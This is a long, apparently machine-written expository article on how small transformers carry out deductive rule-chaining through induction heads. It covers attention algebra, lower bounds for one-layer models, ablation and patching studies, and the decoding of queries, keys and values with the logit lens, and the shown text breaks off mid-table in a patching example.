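# Induction Heads and Rule Chaining: How Small Language Models Carry Out Deductive Inference

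## Deduction from rules and how a transformer processes text

Deduction means drawing conclusions that must be true if the premises are true. Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, can do a good deal of it, and a small branch of research studies how. Much of this research uses puzzles that a person solves in seconds. A network that only has to solve such a puzzle can be tiny, which lets researchers follow its computation from the input to the answer.

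Maltoni and Ferrara (2026), in *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, work with puzzles like this one:

C>D, A>B, B>C, E>F, D>E. Does A>F follow?

Each letter stands for a statement that may be true or false, and A>B ("A implies B") means that if A is true, so is B. A person solving the puzzle by hand looks for a rule that begins with A and finds A>B, second in the list. This rule leads to B, B>C leads to C, and C>D, D>E and E>F lead to F, so the answer is yes. The solution uses all five rules, and their order in the list does not affect it.

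### The logic of the puzzle

Each step uses modus ponens, which concludes "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P". The list never asserts that A is true, so applying modus ponens requires supposing A first. Five applications then give B, C, D, E and F. Since supposing A leads to F, the rule A>F holds. Transitivity gives the same rule without supposing A. It combines A>B and B>C into A>C, and four such combinations reduce the five rules to A>F.

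Logicians call rules of this kind Horn clauses. *Propositional Definite Clauses*, a section of an online textbook at artint.info, describes the general form, in which a rule has one conclusion and any number of premises joined by "and". The rules in the puzzle have exactly one premise each, which makes the puzzle much easier to solve. A solver has to keep track of several established statements at once to use a rule like "A and B imply C", but with single premises it only has to remember the letter it has reached. One can draw the letters as points and the rules as arrows, and the question becomes whether a path of arrows runs from A to F.

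Maltoni and Ferrara call A the head of the rule A>B and B its tail. Logic textbooks usually use "head" for the conclusion, which here is B.

The hand solution above worked forwards from A. Forward chaining keeps a set of established statements, adds the conclusion of any rule whose premises are all in the set, and stops when no rule adds anything new. Backward chaining starts from the goal. To establish F, the solver looks for a rule that ends in F and finds E>F, so E becomes the new goal. D>E then makes D the goal, and so on back to A, which the solver has supposed. Both methods are sound, meaning that they derive only what follows logically. According to artint.info, forward chaining derives every consequence, relevant or not, while backward chaining considers only what is relevant to the goal but may prove the same statement several times. In this puzzle the difference disappears because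 each letter begins at most one rule and ends at most one. Where a letter begins several rules, a solver working forwards has to choose between them, and the direction starts to matter a great deal.

A negative puzzle looks almost the same. Given E>F, C>K, B>C, A>B and D>E, the chain from A runs through B and C and stops at K, so A>F does not follow. The answer is therefore "No", which means only that the given rules do not determine whether A>F is true.

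### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. The description here follows Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, with simplifications.

A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens. In large models a token is often a piece of a word. In Maltoni and Ferrara's implication puzzles it is a single character, and the whole vocabulary has 28 of them: twenty letters, the digits 0 and 1, and six punctuation marks and markers. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that the network learns in training. The embedding of A is the same wherever A stands, so on its own it cannot distinguish the A in A>B from the A in K>A. For that the network adds a positional encoding, a second vector that depends only on the place in the sequence:

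x_i = embedding(token i) + position(i)

This vector is the starting state of the residual stream at position i. The network then applies a series of layers. Each layer computes an update from the current vectors and adds it to them, so earlier contents stay available unless a later addition cancels them. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, compare the stream to a shared memory. The comparison is apt, except that each position in the text has its own stream.

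Only attention moves information from one position to another. An attention head multiplies each residual vector by three learned matrices and so obtains a query q, a key k and a value v. The query at position i and the key at position j give a score:

s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors, and dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with d. The softmax function takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive weights that sum to one. Scores of 4, 0 and 0, for example, become weights of about 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02, so a moderately higher score is enough to make a head concentrate on one position. The head then computes the weighted sum of the values, multiplies it by a fourth matrix and adds the result to the stream at position i. The weighted sums for all positions are the rows of softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V,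 where the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values.

Queries and keys determine which positions an attention head reads from, and values determine what information it retrieves. A head can therefore select a position because of one symbol and retrieve a different symbol from it. Induction heads depend on this to find an earlier occurrence of a symbol and retrieve the symbol next to it.

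Language models also apply a causal mask, which sets the score to minus infinity wherever j is later than i, so that no position receives information from a later one. The five rules come before the query, so the network computes the same thing at their positions whether the query is A>F or anything else. The search for a rule that begins with A can therefore take place only at the query's positions or later.

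The second part of a layer is the feed-forward block, or MLP. It multiplies the vector at each position by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. It uses no information from other positions. Maltoni and Ferrara left the MLPs out of their smallest model, which still solved the puzzle.

After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The simplest way to choose the next token is to pick the most probable one. The program appends the chosen token to the text and runs the network again, repeating these steps to generate the output one token at a time.

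### What written steps add

A forward pass is one run of the network, from the embeddings to the next token. During a forward pass, each layer can use what earlier layers have added to the residual stream, but not the output of later layers. The number of layers therefore limits how many operations the network can perform one after another. Designers fix this number when they build the network, so it does not increase when a problem requires a longer chain of rules.

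Writing out intermediate steps, known as chain-of-thought, loosens the limit. Maltoni and Ferrara train their model to answer the puzzle with the string A>B,B>C,C>D,D>E,E>F-1, where the final 1 means yes. (For a broken chain, the model fills the unused places with underscores and ends with 0.) The string has 21 characters, so the network runs 21 times, each time with the characters already written as part of its input. With two layers, that allows up to 42 layer computations in sequence, compared with two for a bare yes or no. The written text also stores results. Once the model has written B, it can continue from B without working out again how it got there. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) describes each intermediate token as a kind of recurrent state.

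Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer of fixed depth that writes T intermediate tokens can compute anything that a network of T logic gates can. They also trained transformers on three tasks that probably cannot be done in parallel, including composing permutations and repeatedly squaring a number. When the models wrote out intermediate steps, they succeeded once their depth passed a small threshold. Otherwise, they needed many layers or failed.

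The number of written steps matters too. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, a transformer without written steps can, under realistic assumptions about numerical precision, solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are problems that networks of logic gates can solve without getting deeper as the input grows. The transformer is still limited to TC⁰ if its chain-of-thought grows only with the logarithm of the input length. If the chain-of-thought grows polynomially, a transformer with an idealised form of attention can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. Most theorists believe that this class is much larger than TC⁰, though Kolaitis and Sengupta noted in August 2026 that nobody had proved it.

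These theorems are about problems that grow without limit. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) treats the single forward pass as a cause of systematic failures on multi-step tasks, and this must be right for long enough chains. But the theory does not prevent a six-layer network from following five rules without writing out the intermediate steps. Only experiments can show whether training produces such a network.

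Maltoni and Ferrara distinguish between horizontal and vertical reasoning. In horizontal reasoning, the model spreads the inference over successive output tokens, and each written step becomes input for the next. In vertical reasoning, also called implicit reasoning, the model carries out the inference across its layers before it produces the first output token.

### Rule or shortcut

A small transformer could answer such puzzles almost perfectly without having learned to deduce. Here, a model has learned the rule if it answers correctly for any symbols, any order of the rules and any chain length that it can represent. The definition is limited to what the model can represent because a model with embeddings for twenty letters has no vector for a twenty-first, so failing on that letter would not show whether it can deduce. The model might instead rely on a shortcut, a feature of the data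 that predicts the right answer without the inference, such as the number of rules in the problem. It should then fail on problems where that feature no longer predicts the answer.

High accuracy on freshly generated puzzles rules out memorisation. Maltoni and Ferrara trained on 3,072 puzzles, and by their count the generator can produce about 469 billion. But high accuracy does not rule out the shortcut, because fresh puzzles from the same generator carry the same correlations as the training set. If the shortcut and the rule agree on 99.9 percent of what the generator produces, a model that follows the shortcut scores 99.9 percent on any number of new samples. A generator that can produce every possible puzzle does not help much, since those on which the two disagree may hardly ever come up.

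Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, showed that this happens in practice. Their problems consisted of facts and Horn rules with one to three premises, and the model had to judge whether a given statement followed, which took up to six steps. They used BERT, a language model from 2018 without a causal mask. First they set its parameters by hand so that each layer after the first performed one step of forward chaining. This version solved every problem, so the network had the capacity for the task. Then they trained BERT in the usual way, on problems from two generators. One picked facts and rules at random and worked out the answers, while the other picked the answers first and then rules that fitted them. Either generator could produce any such problem. The table gives accuracy in percent by number of steps.

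| Training problems | Test problems | 0 steps | 3 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8 | 96.0 | 57.3 |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.0 |
| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3 | 54.2 | 69.2 |

When Zhang and colleagues trained BERT on problems from two generators together, it did well on both, but its accuracy fell to 55.2 percent on six-step problems from a slightly altered version of the second generator. Random guessing would score 50 percent. BERT is weak by present standards, but the argument does not depend on its strength. The laws of logic are the same for every generator, so a model that had learned them would not have lost accuracy when the generator changed.

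Failure on a second generator is thus strong evidence against a learned rule, but success is weaker evidence for one, because the two generators may share a correlation that nobody has thought of. This is one reason to look inside the model for a circuit, a set of components and connections that perform an identifiable computation. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes the main ways to test whether a component matters. Ablation removes a component's contribution, for instance by replacing its output with zeros, to see what the model can no longer do. Activation patching replaces a component's activation with its activation on another input, to test the component's causal effect on the model's output.

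### Small models and pretrained models

Researchers have looked for deductive circuits in two kinds of model, and Maltoni and Ferrara acknowledge weaknesses in both. In one line of work, researchers train a small transformer from scratch on a single task. The model usually reaches near-perfect accuracy, and it has so few parts that researchers can hope to explain all of them, including which symbol a given attention head fetches and from where. But a large model may not solve a logical problem the same way a small one does.

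The other line of research studies pretrained models, which have learned from large collections of ordinary text without special training on the puzzle. These models are much closer to the systems people use, but they often solve only 70 to 80 percent of the problems. To keep the analysis manageable, researchers seldom use problems that need more than two rules. The resulting accounts tend to identify stages of processing and the heads involved in each, without explaining how the network encodes a rule. Often they also cannot exclude the possibility that the model uses a sophisticated shortcut.

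How far results from small models apply to large ones depends on what Rai and colleagues call universality, the extent to which different models form similar circuits. Even if every large model worked differently, a fully explained small one would still show that ordinary training can produce a network that follows the rules. So for deduction, it seems too strong to say, as Sawant and Krejčí do, that the effort to understand large models would be practically doomed without universality.

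## How an induction head works

An induction head is an attention head that continues patterns from earlier in a text. If A stood directly before B earlier and the model has just read another A, the head raises the score of B as the next token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic identified such heads by analyzing small transformers without MLPs in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). The name comes from inductive reasoning, the expectation that a pattern will continue, and has nothing to do with deduction.

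*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defined these heads by a test. The model reads a sequence of tokens twice. The tokens are random, so knowing which words usually go together does not help predict them. A head counts as an induction head if, during the repeat, it attends to the token that followed the current one the first time (prefix matching) and raises that token's score (copying).

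### The two-layer circuit

Suppose the model has read these ten tokens:

K A B D C H E G F A

B followed A before, so an induction head at the last A should promote B. This takes two attention heads in different layers.

The first-layer head is a previous-token head. At every position, it attends to the position just before, whatever token stands there, and adds that token's identity to its own residual stream. Positional encodings are enough for this. In one common encoding, as Elhage and colleagues point out, moving one place along the text amounts to rotating the positional vector, and a learned matrix can undo a rotation by any fixed amount. After the first layer, the stream at the third position is roughly

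x₃ = e(B) + position(3) + M e(A)

Here e(B) is the embedding of B, and M is the product W_O W_V, where the head's value matrix W_V extracts the information and its output matrix W_O writes it into the stream. M can write A into a part of the vector that ordinary embeddings hardly use, so later heads can distinguish "this token is A" from "the token before this one is A".

The second-layer head is the induction head. Its query at the last A encodes the current token, while each of its keys encodes the preceding token, which the first head stored at that position. The query therefore matches the third position, which holds B and the information that A came before it, and the head retrieves B. If the keys encoded the tokens at their own positions instead, the query would match the earlier A, and the head would retrieve A.

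The algebra shows how the two heads connect. With q = W_Q x and k = W_K x, and leaving out the division by √d, the score between positions i and j is

s_ij = x_iᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) x_j

The bracket is the query-key matrix. Inserting the first head's contribution for x_j gives the term that matters, where t_i is the token at position i:

e(t_i)ᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K M) e(t_{j−1})

This term compares the current token with the token before position j. For the circuit to work, the combined matrix W_Qᵀ W_K M must give a high value when the two tokens match and a low value otherwise. Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement key composition because one head's output becomes part of another head's keys.

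A separate product determines what the head does with the position it has found. The second head's own output-value matrix W_O W_V turns e(B) into an addition to the stream at the last A. The final matrix of the network, W_U, then converts it into scores:

W_U W_O W_V e(B)

In a copying head, the highest of these scores belongs to B, and the same holds for every other token the head might retrieve.

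Elhage and colleagues checked both products in a trained two-layer model by computing their eigenvalues, the factors by which a matrix stretches certain vectors. Positive eigenvalues suggest that tokens match or promote themselves. All the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues in both products. The measure is imperfect because a matrix can have positive eigenvalues and still lower the scores of some tokens it should copy. But the heads also behaved as predicted on a random sequence repeated three times.

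Olsson and colleagues saw signs that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, reaches the same result using positions. An early head finds the previous copy of the current token and retrieves its position, and a later head moves that position forward by one and attends there. This only works if the residual stream contains positions. Many newer models use rotary encodings, which rotate queries and keys according to position and add nothing to the stream. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026) calculates how far each head's scores can depend on distance in four such models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters. In each model, the ten strongest induction heads were among the 30 percent of heads whose scores can depend least on distance. This would be expected of heads that match tokens by content, but many heads that are not induction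 heads also depend little on distance.

### How strong the match must be

Suppose that the match in the ten-token example scores 6 and the other nine positions score 0. The weight on B is then

e⁶ / (e⁶ + 9) = 403.4 / 412.4 ≈ 0.98

The head retrieves almost only B. With a match score of 2, however, the weight on B is e² / (e² + 9) = 7.4 / 16.4, or about 0.45. More than half of what the head retrieves comes from the wrong positions, about 6 percent from each. B still has the largest share, but if eight of the other positions held the same token, such as a comma, that token would outweigh B.

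Longer texts require a higher match score to keep the same weight. With 999 other positions, a score of 6 gives a weight of only 0.29, and a score of about 10.8 is needed to get back to 0.98. The required score grows with the logarithm of the length, and a trained network can usually produce scores that high.

A high match score doesn't help an induction head choose between equally good matches. If A has occurred twice before, once followed by B and once by C, both positions match equally well and each gets an attention weight of almost one half. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes heads in large models that help with this. These "context matching heads" act before the induction heads and steer them towards the successor that fits the current context. Ablating just one of them substantially reduced an induction head's attention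 to the right successor.

### Why one layer is not enough

In a one-layer model, every key comes directly from a token's embedding and position. The key at the third position contains B but not A, so a query for A can't match it. According to Elhage and colleagues, one-layer models learn skip-trigrams instead. For example, when "keep" appears earlier in the text and the current token is "in", the model promotes "mind". The head stores separately which earlier tokens matter to the current one and which next tokens an earlier token makes likely. As a result, a head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay". Skip-trigrams also come from the training data, whereas an induction head works for a pair of tokens that never appeared together in training.

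A big enough one-layer model can still get round the problem, and Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved how its size must grow. Their task is to output, at every position, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or a special symbol if there was none. Suppose a one-layer transformer with h attention heads, embedding dimension m and p bits of numerical precision does this correctly for every sequence of length n over an alphabet of three symbols. Then

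h · m · p = Ω(n)

which means that the product grows at least in proportion to n. The theorem allows queries, keys and values to be any functions of token and position, and any function may process the result at each position afterwards. A better MLP therefore does not help.

The proof turns the transformer into a way of sending messages. Alice has k bits, f₁ to f_k. Bob has a number between 1 and k and must name the bit at that place, with only a single message from Alice to go on. She does not know his number, so she has to send at least k bits. Now let the two of them build the sequence

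e₁ f₁ e₂ f₂ … e_k f_k ?

in which Bob sets e_i to "?" at his number and to 0 everywhere else. The token that followed the earlier "?" is the bit he needs, so the transformer's last output solves his problem. To compute that output, each attention head takes a weighted average over all positions, and this average splits into a part from Alice's positions and a part from Bob's. For each head, Alice only has to send the average over her own positions, which is m numbers, and the logarithm of their total weight. Her whole message takes some constant times hmp bits. Since it must contain at least k bits, and k is (n − 1)/2, the bound follows.

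The argument does not apply to two layers, because after the first layer the vector at each of Alice's positions can depend on Bob's symbol just before it, so she cannot compute her part alone. According to Sanford and colleagues, two layers are enough with a fixed number of heads and a fixed dimension, if the precision grows with log n and the alphabet has at most n symbols. For the basic version of the task, *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two layers with one head each and no MLPs are enough. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) extends the two-layer result to heads that match on the last k tokens, for any k.

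The lower bound barely constrains one-layer models on short prompts. A one-layer model with four heads, 64 dimensions and 16 bits of precision has hmp = 4,096, while a puzzle with five rules takes about two dozen characters. Such a model may still fail to learn the task. Sanford and colleagues mention 2023 experiments by Bietti and colleagues, who found one-layer transformers hard to train on it and succeeded with two layers.

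### The evidence of 2022

Olsson and colleagues hypothesized that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large language models. They defined in-context learning as a model predicting later tokens better than early ones, and measured it as the difference in loss, or prediction error, between the 50th and the 500th token. They tracked 34 transformers through training.

In models with more than one layer, in-context learning appeared abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. The difference in loss between early and late tokens in a text rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats and stayed there. At 0.4 nats, the model gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as early on. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training curve showed a bump. One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and hardly any in-context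 learning.

Two things that happen at once could have a common cause, so the team changed the architecture. In the modified models, each head could mix a token's key with the key of the token before it, in a proportion learned in training. This gives a head the shifted keys that a single layer otherwise lacks, without a previous-token head. In-context learning then developed even in one-layer models, and it came earlier in deeper ones.

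Ablation gave the most direct evidence. When Olsson and colleagues removed the induction heads from small models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning disappeared. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) later tested what each layer contributes in a two-layer model with 99.99 percent accuracy. Cutting the direct path from the first-layer heads to the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. The first-layer heads therefore contributed through the information they passed to the second layer, as the circuit requires.

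The evidence was much weaker for large models. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations of their full-size models and rated the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning there as "medium" and correlational. In a model with 13 billion parameters, they found heads that passed the copying test and also did more abstract things. One matched words across English, French and German. Another, given labelled pairs such as a month and an animal, put about 65 percent of its attention on earlier examples of the same category. These cases make the hypothesis plausible, but a few well-chosen heads cannot show what produces in-context learning overall. The team also suggested an alternative, that training might reach a point at which layers begin to work together in many ways, with induction heads only the most visible result.

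### What later work changed

The account of the basic circuit has held up well, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, still uses induction heads as a case study in three chapters. The broader claims about induction heads have held up less well.

Much of the disagreement comes from the term "in-context learning", which most researchers use for learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task that the examples demonstrate. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in the examples, inserted a head's average output from intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered. They then ablated both kinds of head in twelve models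 with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Accuracy on tasks learned from examples depended mainly on the function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads did no more harm than removing random heads, as long as the strongest function-vector heads were kept. On Olsson and colleagues' measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in most of the larger models. Both results can be right, but Olsson and colleagues' result is not evidence about learning from examples.

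Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training, and they suspect that the simpler induction mechanism helps the network learn the function-vector one. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "symbolic induction heads", which continue patterns of abstract roles instead of particular tokens. The outputs of these heads can also be thought of as function vectors, so the competing accounts may partly describe the same heads.

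Induction heads remain important for copying tasks in large models. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) tested models on recalling lists in order. After recalling one item, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct went on to the next with a probability of 0.98. Ablating 50 induction heads reduced this to 0.28, while ablating 50 random heads reduced it only to 0.90. In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B could not detect repeated patterns after more than three of its strongest induction heads were removed, though it partly compensated when the repetition was semantic. Looking up a rule in a list is closer to these tasks than to learning a new task from examples.

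Induction heads also matter more in some architectures than in others. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports that models which gain layers during training or run the same layers repeatedly depend more on induction heads than ordinary models do, especially late in a long text.

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, estimated which training samples contributed most to induction heads in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. Many of these samples were repetitive text such as LaTeX and XML. Leaving out the top contributors, at most 10 percent of all samples, made the heads form later, and repeating them made the heads form earlier. Random samples had no such effect. In-context learning shifted in the same direction as the heads. Chen and colleagues regard this as direct causal evidence for the link between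 induction heads and in-context learning. It is good evidence, but repetitive text might also teach a model to use its context in other ways.

The set of heads that act as induction heads also changes during training. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, followed three models of about a billion parameters through training. The ability to continue repeated pairs appeared early, but of the heads in either the earliest or the final set of induction heads, only about a third were in both. In OLMoE, the two strongest early heads had lost the pattern almost entirely by the end. Some former induction heads came to attend mostly to the first token of the text, and ablating them no longer affected the task. Others came to attend to the previous copy of the current token, and these still mattered: removing one lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points, a large part of the 4 to 5 percent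 that the model achieved on this artificial test. The minimal two-layer circuit contains no such head, so the behavioural test evidently misses part of what larger models use. Xu had only one training run per model, and a particular head may well develop differently in another.

### The look-up half of modus ponens

Suppose a prompt lists rules as pairs, so that "A B" means that A implies B. When A appears again, an induction head finds the pair and makes B more likely as the next token. Modus ponens requires the same look-up, because applying it to A means finding a rule that begins with A and taking its conclusion. The circuit does not depend on which letters are used or where the pair is in the list. If the rules contain a symbol between the letters, as in A>B, the principle is the same, but the match has to reach back two places from B to A instead of one.

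The circuit does not represent rules. Olsson and colleagues give an example from the opening of the first Harry Potter book, where "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. Models got worse at predicting "Potter" once their induction heads had formed, because they now predicted "Dursley" again. The question in the implication puzzle causes the same problem. "Does A>F follow?" puts F after A, just as the rule A>B puts B after A. A head that only matches the letter before the arrow would give both the same weight, and so would promote F, the conclusion being asked about, as strongly as B, the one that the rules support.

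The circuit does not distinguish a rule's premise from its conclusion either. If the list reads A B C D, meaning that A implies B and C implies D, an induction head at a later B promotes C, although no rule leads from B to C. Commas between the pairs would prevent this error only because the head would promote a comma instead of C.

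## How the claims about the two-layer circuit were tested

Maltoni and Ferrara explain how their smallest model, which has two layers, writes out a chain through a series of copying and matching steps. For each listed rule A>B, the first layer copies A to the position of B, which then holds both letters. Rule completion starts when the model has written "A>". The first layer copies this A to the arrow, and the second layer matches it against the copy in the list and retrieves B. Rule chaining takes place at the next comma. The first layer copies B there, and the second layer matches it against the beginnings of the rules to find the one that continues the chain. The network contains only attention weights and vectors of 128 numbers, so claims about letters require a way to translate those numbers into letters.

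### Finding letters in the residual stream

The logit lens takes the matrix that normally turns the last layer's output into token scores and applies it to the residual stream at an earlier point. The result is a ranking of all 28 tokens. In this model, input and output share the same embeddings, so the score of token t for a stream vector x is

score(t) = e(t) · x

A gets a high score if the first layer has added something close to e(A), because the product of a vector with itself is large. After the first layer, the top-ranked token at the arrow in "A>" is indeed A rather than the arrow.

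The logit lens only works if the first layer writes A in roughly the same form as A's embedding. A larger network may store a copied letter in a form that the output matrix does not map back to that letter, and the logit lens then misses it. The tuned lens, which Barez and colleagues describe, reduces this problem by learning a separate correction for each layer. Maltoni and Ferrara could do without it because their model has only two layers and shares its embeddings between input and output. Even so, the logit lens was not exact. At the dash before the verdict, where the model should hold the goal letter F, the lens ranked F only third.

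A common alternative is a linear probe, a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, trained to predict some property from the stream vector. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) used probes on a transformer that finds paths through trees. They trained the probe to predict both nodes of an edge from the vector at the second node. Its F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect classifier, was 0.11 before the first layer and 1.00 after it. The first layer must therefore have brought the identity of the first node to that position.

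A probe finds any information that is encoded linearly, even if the network never uses it. According to Barez and colleagues, the logit lens has the same weakness, because it shows what can be recovered from a vector but not how later computation uses it.

### Links that depend on position

Some attention links always connect the same two positions, while others depend on the letters. To tell them apart, Maltoni and Ferrara averaged the attention weights over many puzzles. A link that always runs to the previous position keeps its full weight in the average. The rules come in random order, so a link to the rule that begins with A runs to each of the five places about a fifth of the time, and its average weight at each place is about 0.2.

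A cut-off well above 0.2 separates the two kinds of link cleanly. For the final verdict, however, Maltoni and Ferrara averaged over the positive puzzles, kept links with weights as low as 0.1 and concluded that all of these links depend on position alone. A search for F among the five written rules would also produce averages of about this size, because the chain can end in any of the five places. The averages therefore do not show how the model reaches its verdict.

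### Decoding queries, keys and values

The logit lens shows which letters a position holds, but a position can hold two, and the lens does not show which one the second layer uses for matching and which it retrieves. Finding this out requires decoding the queries, keys and values. These are in a different format from the residual stream, so the output matrix cannot decode them directly.

Maltoni and Ferrara map them back with a truncated pseudoinverse. Singular value decomposition writes any of the three matrices as

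W = U Σ Vᵀ

The columns of V are directions in the residual stream, the diagonal entries σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … of Σ give the factor by which W stretches each of them, and the columns of U are the directions in which the results point. Because the model has a single attention head per layer, each W is a square matrix of 128 by 128, typically of full rank. Such a matrix loses nothing. From the query q = Wx, its inverse recovers the whole of x:

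W⁻¹ q = W⁻¹ W x = x

Decoding the key and the value at a position in this way would therefore rank the letters in the same order for both, which is the order the logit lens already gives for the stream.

The truncated version keeps only the k largest singular values. One chooses a threshold and takes the smallest k for which

s_k = (σ₁ + … + σ_k) / (σ₁ + … + σ₁₂₈)

reaches it. With four singular values of 4, 3, 2 and 1, for example, a threshold of 0.8 keeps the first three, which make up 0.9 of the total. The pseudoinverse is then

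W_k⁺ = V_k Σ_k⁺ U_kᵀ

where Σ_k⁺ contains the reciprocals of the k values kept. Applying it to q gives

W_k⁺ q = V_k V_kᵀ x

This is the part of the stream vector that lies in the k directions W stretches most. The logit lens can decode it like any other stream vector.

For queries and values, thresholds of 0.75 to 0.85 worked best and left about 50 of the 128 dimensions. Keys needed 0.95 to 0.99, which left about 110. Maltoni and Ferrara chose these thresholds by hand and write that an automatic method is still needed.

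The decoded value is stronger evidence for the account than the decoded key. After the first layer, the position of B in the listed rule A>B holds both letters, and the logit lens ranks the copied A first. The value decoded from this position is B, so the value matrix must favor the letter that the lens ranks lower. The key decodes to A, as the account requires, but a method that discards only 18 of 128 dimensions would probably return A whatever the key matrix selects.

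Decoding queries and keys separately also poses a mathematical problem. Attention scores depend only on the product W_Qᵀ W_K. Multiplying W_Q by an invertible matrix R and W_K by the inverse of Rᵀ leaves every score the same, but it generally changes the singular values of both matrices and the directions that truncation keeps. Two networks that behave identically could therefore give different decoded letters. Decomposing the product instead would avoid this.

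### The check on 4,096 new puzzles

Maltoni and Ferrara illustrate the circuit with an example puzzle, which may be unrepresentative, so they also checked it on 4,096 puzzles the model had not seen. For rule completion, the letter the first layer was expected to copy had an average rank of 1.072 in the logit lens, and 99.2 percent of the second layer's attention went to the expected position. For rule chaining, the figures were 1.011 and 99.8 percent. The expected letters had average ranks between 1.000 and 1.040 in the decoded queries, keys and values.

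The best possible rank is 1, so an average rank of 1.072 means that the copied letter ranked second or lower in at most 7.2 percent of cases. The example was therefore typical of the model.

These numbers come from observing the network as it runs normally, and Maltoni and Ferrara call their methods passive. A high attention weight does not generally show that what an attention head retrieves affects the output, because later layers may ignore or cancel it, but this network has no layers after the second. After the first layer, the stream at the arrow favors A, yet the model writes B, and only the second layer comes in between. That layer puts 99.2 percent of its attention on the position of B, so it is hard to see where else B could come from.

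It is less certain why the second layer attends there. The match may come from the copied A or from other information in the same vectors, such as position. Maltoni and Ferrara see this possibility in rule chaining, where a search for B should find the B that begins a rule, not the one that ends A>B. The positions where rules begin also carry some information from a comma, and the query comes from a comma, so the match may use both the letter and the comma.

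The results also describe only models that learned the task, and about 20 percent of training runs produced such a model within 250 epochs. Maltoni and Ferrara examined other successful models and found the same process with minor variations. This supports a claim about how successful two-layer models work, but not about what training usually produces.

### Testing by intervention

Activation patching tests whether a vector matters by changing it and observing the output. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method in three runs. The clean run processes the original prompt and stores the activations. The corrupted run processes an altered prompt that lacks the relevant information or has a different answer. In the third run, the researcher copies one activation from one of these runs into the other and lets the rest of the computation continue.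 Inserting a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the component is necessary, while inserting a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer.

The usual measure is the logit difference between the two candidate answers r and r′:

LD = logit(r) − logit(r′)

When researchers restore a clean activation, they often express the effect as a share of the gap between the two runs:

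recovery = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

A value near 1 means the activation carries almost everything that distinguishes the two prompts. Barez and colleagues warn that the measure can exceed 1 or fall below 0, and becomes unstable when the two runs hardly differ.

*A Implies B* (2025), a study of rule-based problems in large pretrained models, describes the same procedure in terms of causal mediation analysis. The input affects the output partly through a chosen component, the mediator, and partly through other paths. Keeping the input fixed while giving the mediator its corrupted value measures the indirect effect, which is the part that runs through the mediator. If the mediator consists of all components outside a supposed circuit and corrupting them hardly changes the output, the circuit is sufficient.

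In that study, the researchers also patched the queries, keys and values of an attention head separately. To test whether a head uses its keys to locate a rule, they changed the order of the rules and patched only the keys. This design suits the two-layer model well. Take the puzzle

C>D, A>B, B>C, E>F, D>E. Does A>F follow?

and stop when the model has written "A>". The next letter should be B. Now exchange the first two rules:

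A>B, C>D, B>C, E>F, D>E. Does A>F follow?

The next letter is again B. "Induction Heads and Rule Chaining" records the second layer's keys at the tails of the first two rules in this second run. It then runs the original puzzle with these keys inserted and everything else unchanged. The table shows what the two positions should contain.

| Position | Original key | Inserted key | Value (unchanged) |
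|---|---|---|---|
| Tail of the first rule | C | A | D |
| Tail of the second rule | A | C | B |

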